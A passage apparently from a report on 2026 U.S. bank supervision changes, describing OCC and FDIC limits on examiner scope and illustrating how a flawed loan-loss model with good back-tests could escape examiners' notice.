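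In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also narrowed their own role, telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limiting how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, arguing that these policies could hinder oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

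Whether examiners catch a wrong mechanism depends largely on how they interpret "material". A flawed model of losses on $10 billion of loans is a material risk, and an examiner is free to ask about it. But at the end of year 4, the bank in the example has low losses, a perfect back-test and a simple model. An examiner looking for signs of financial trouble would find none. To find the flaw, the examiner would have to ask what the model predicts when unemployment rises and interest rates fall.
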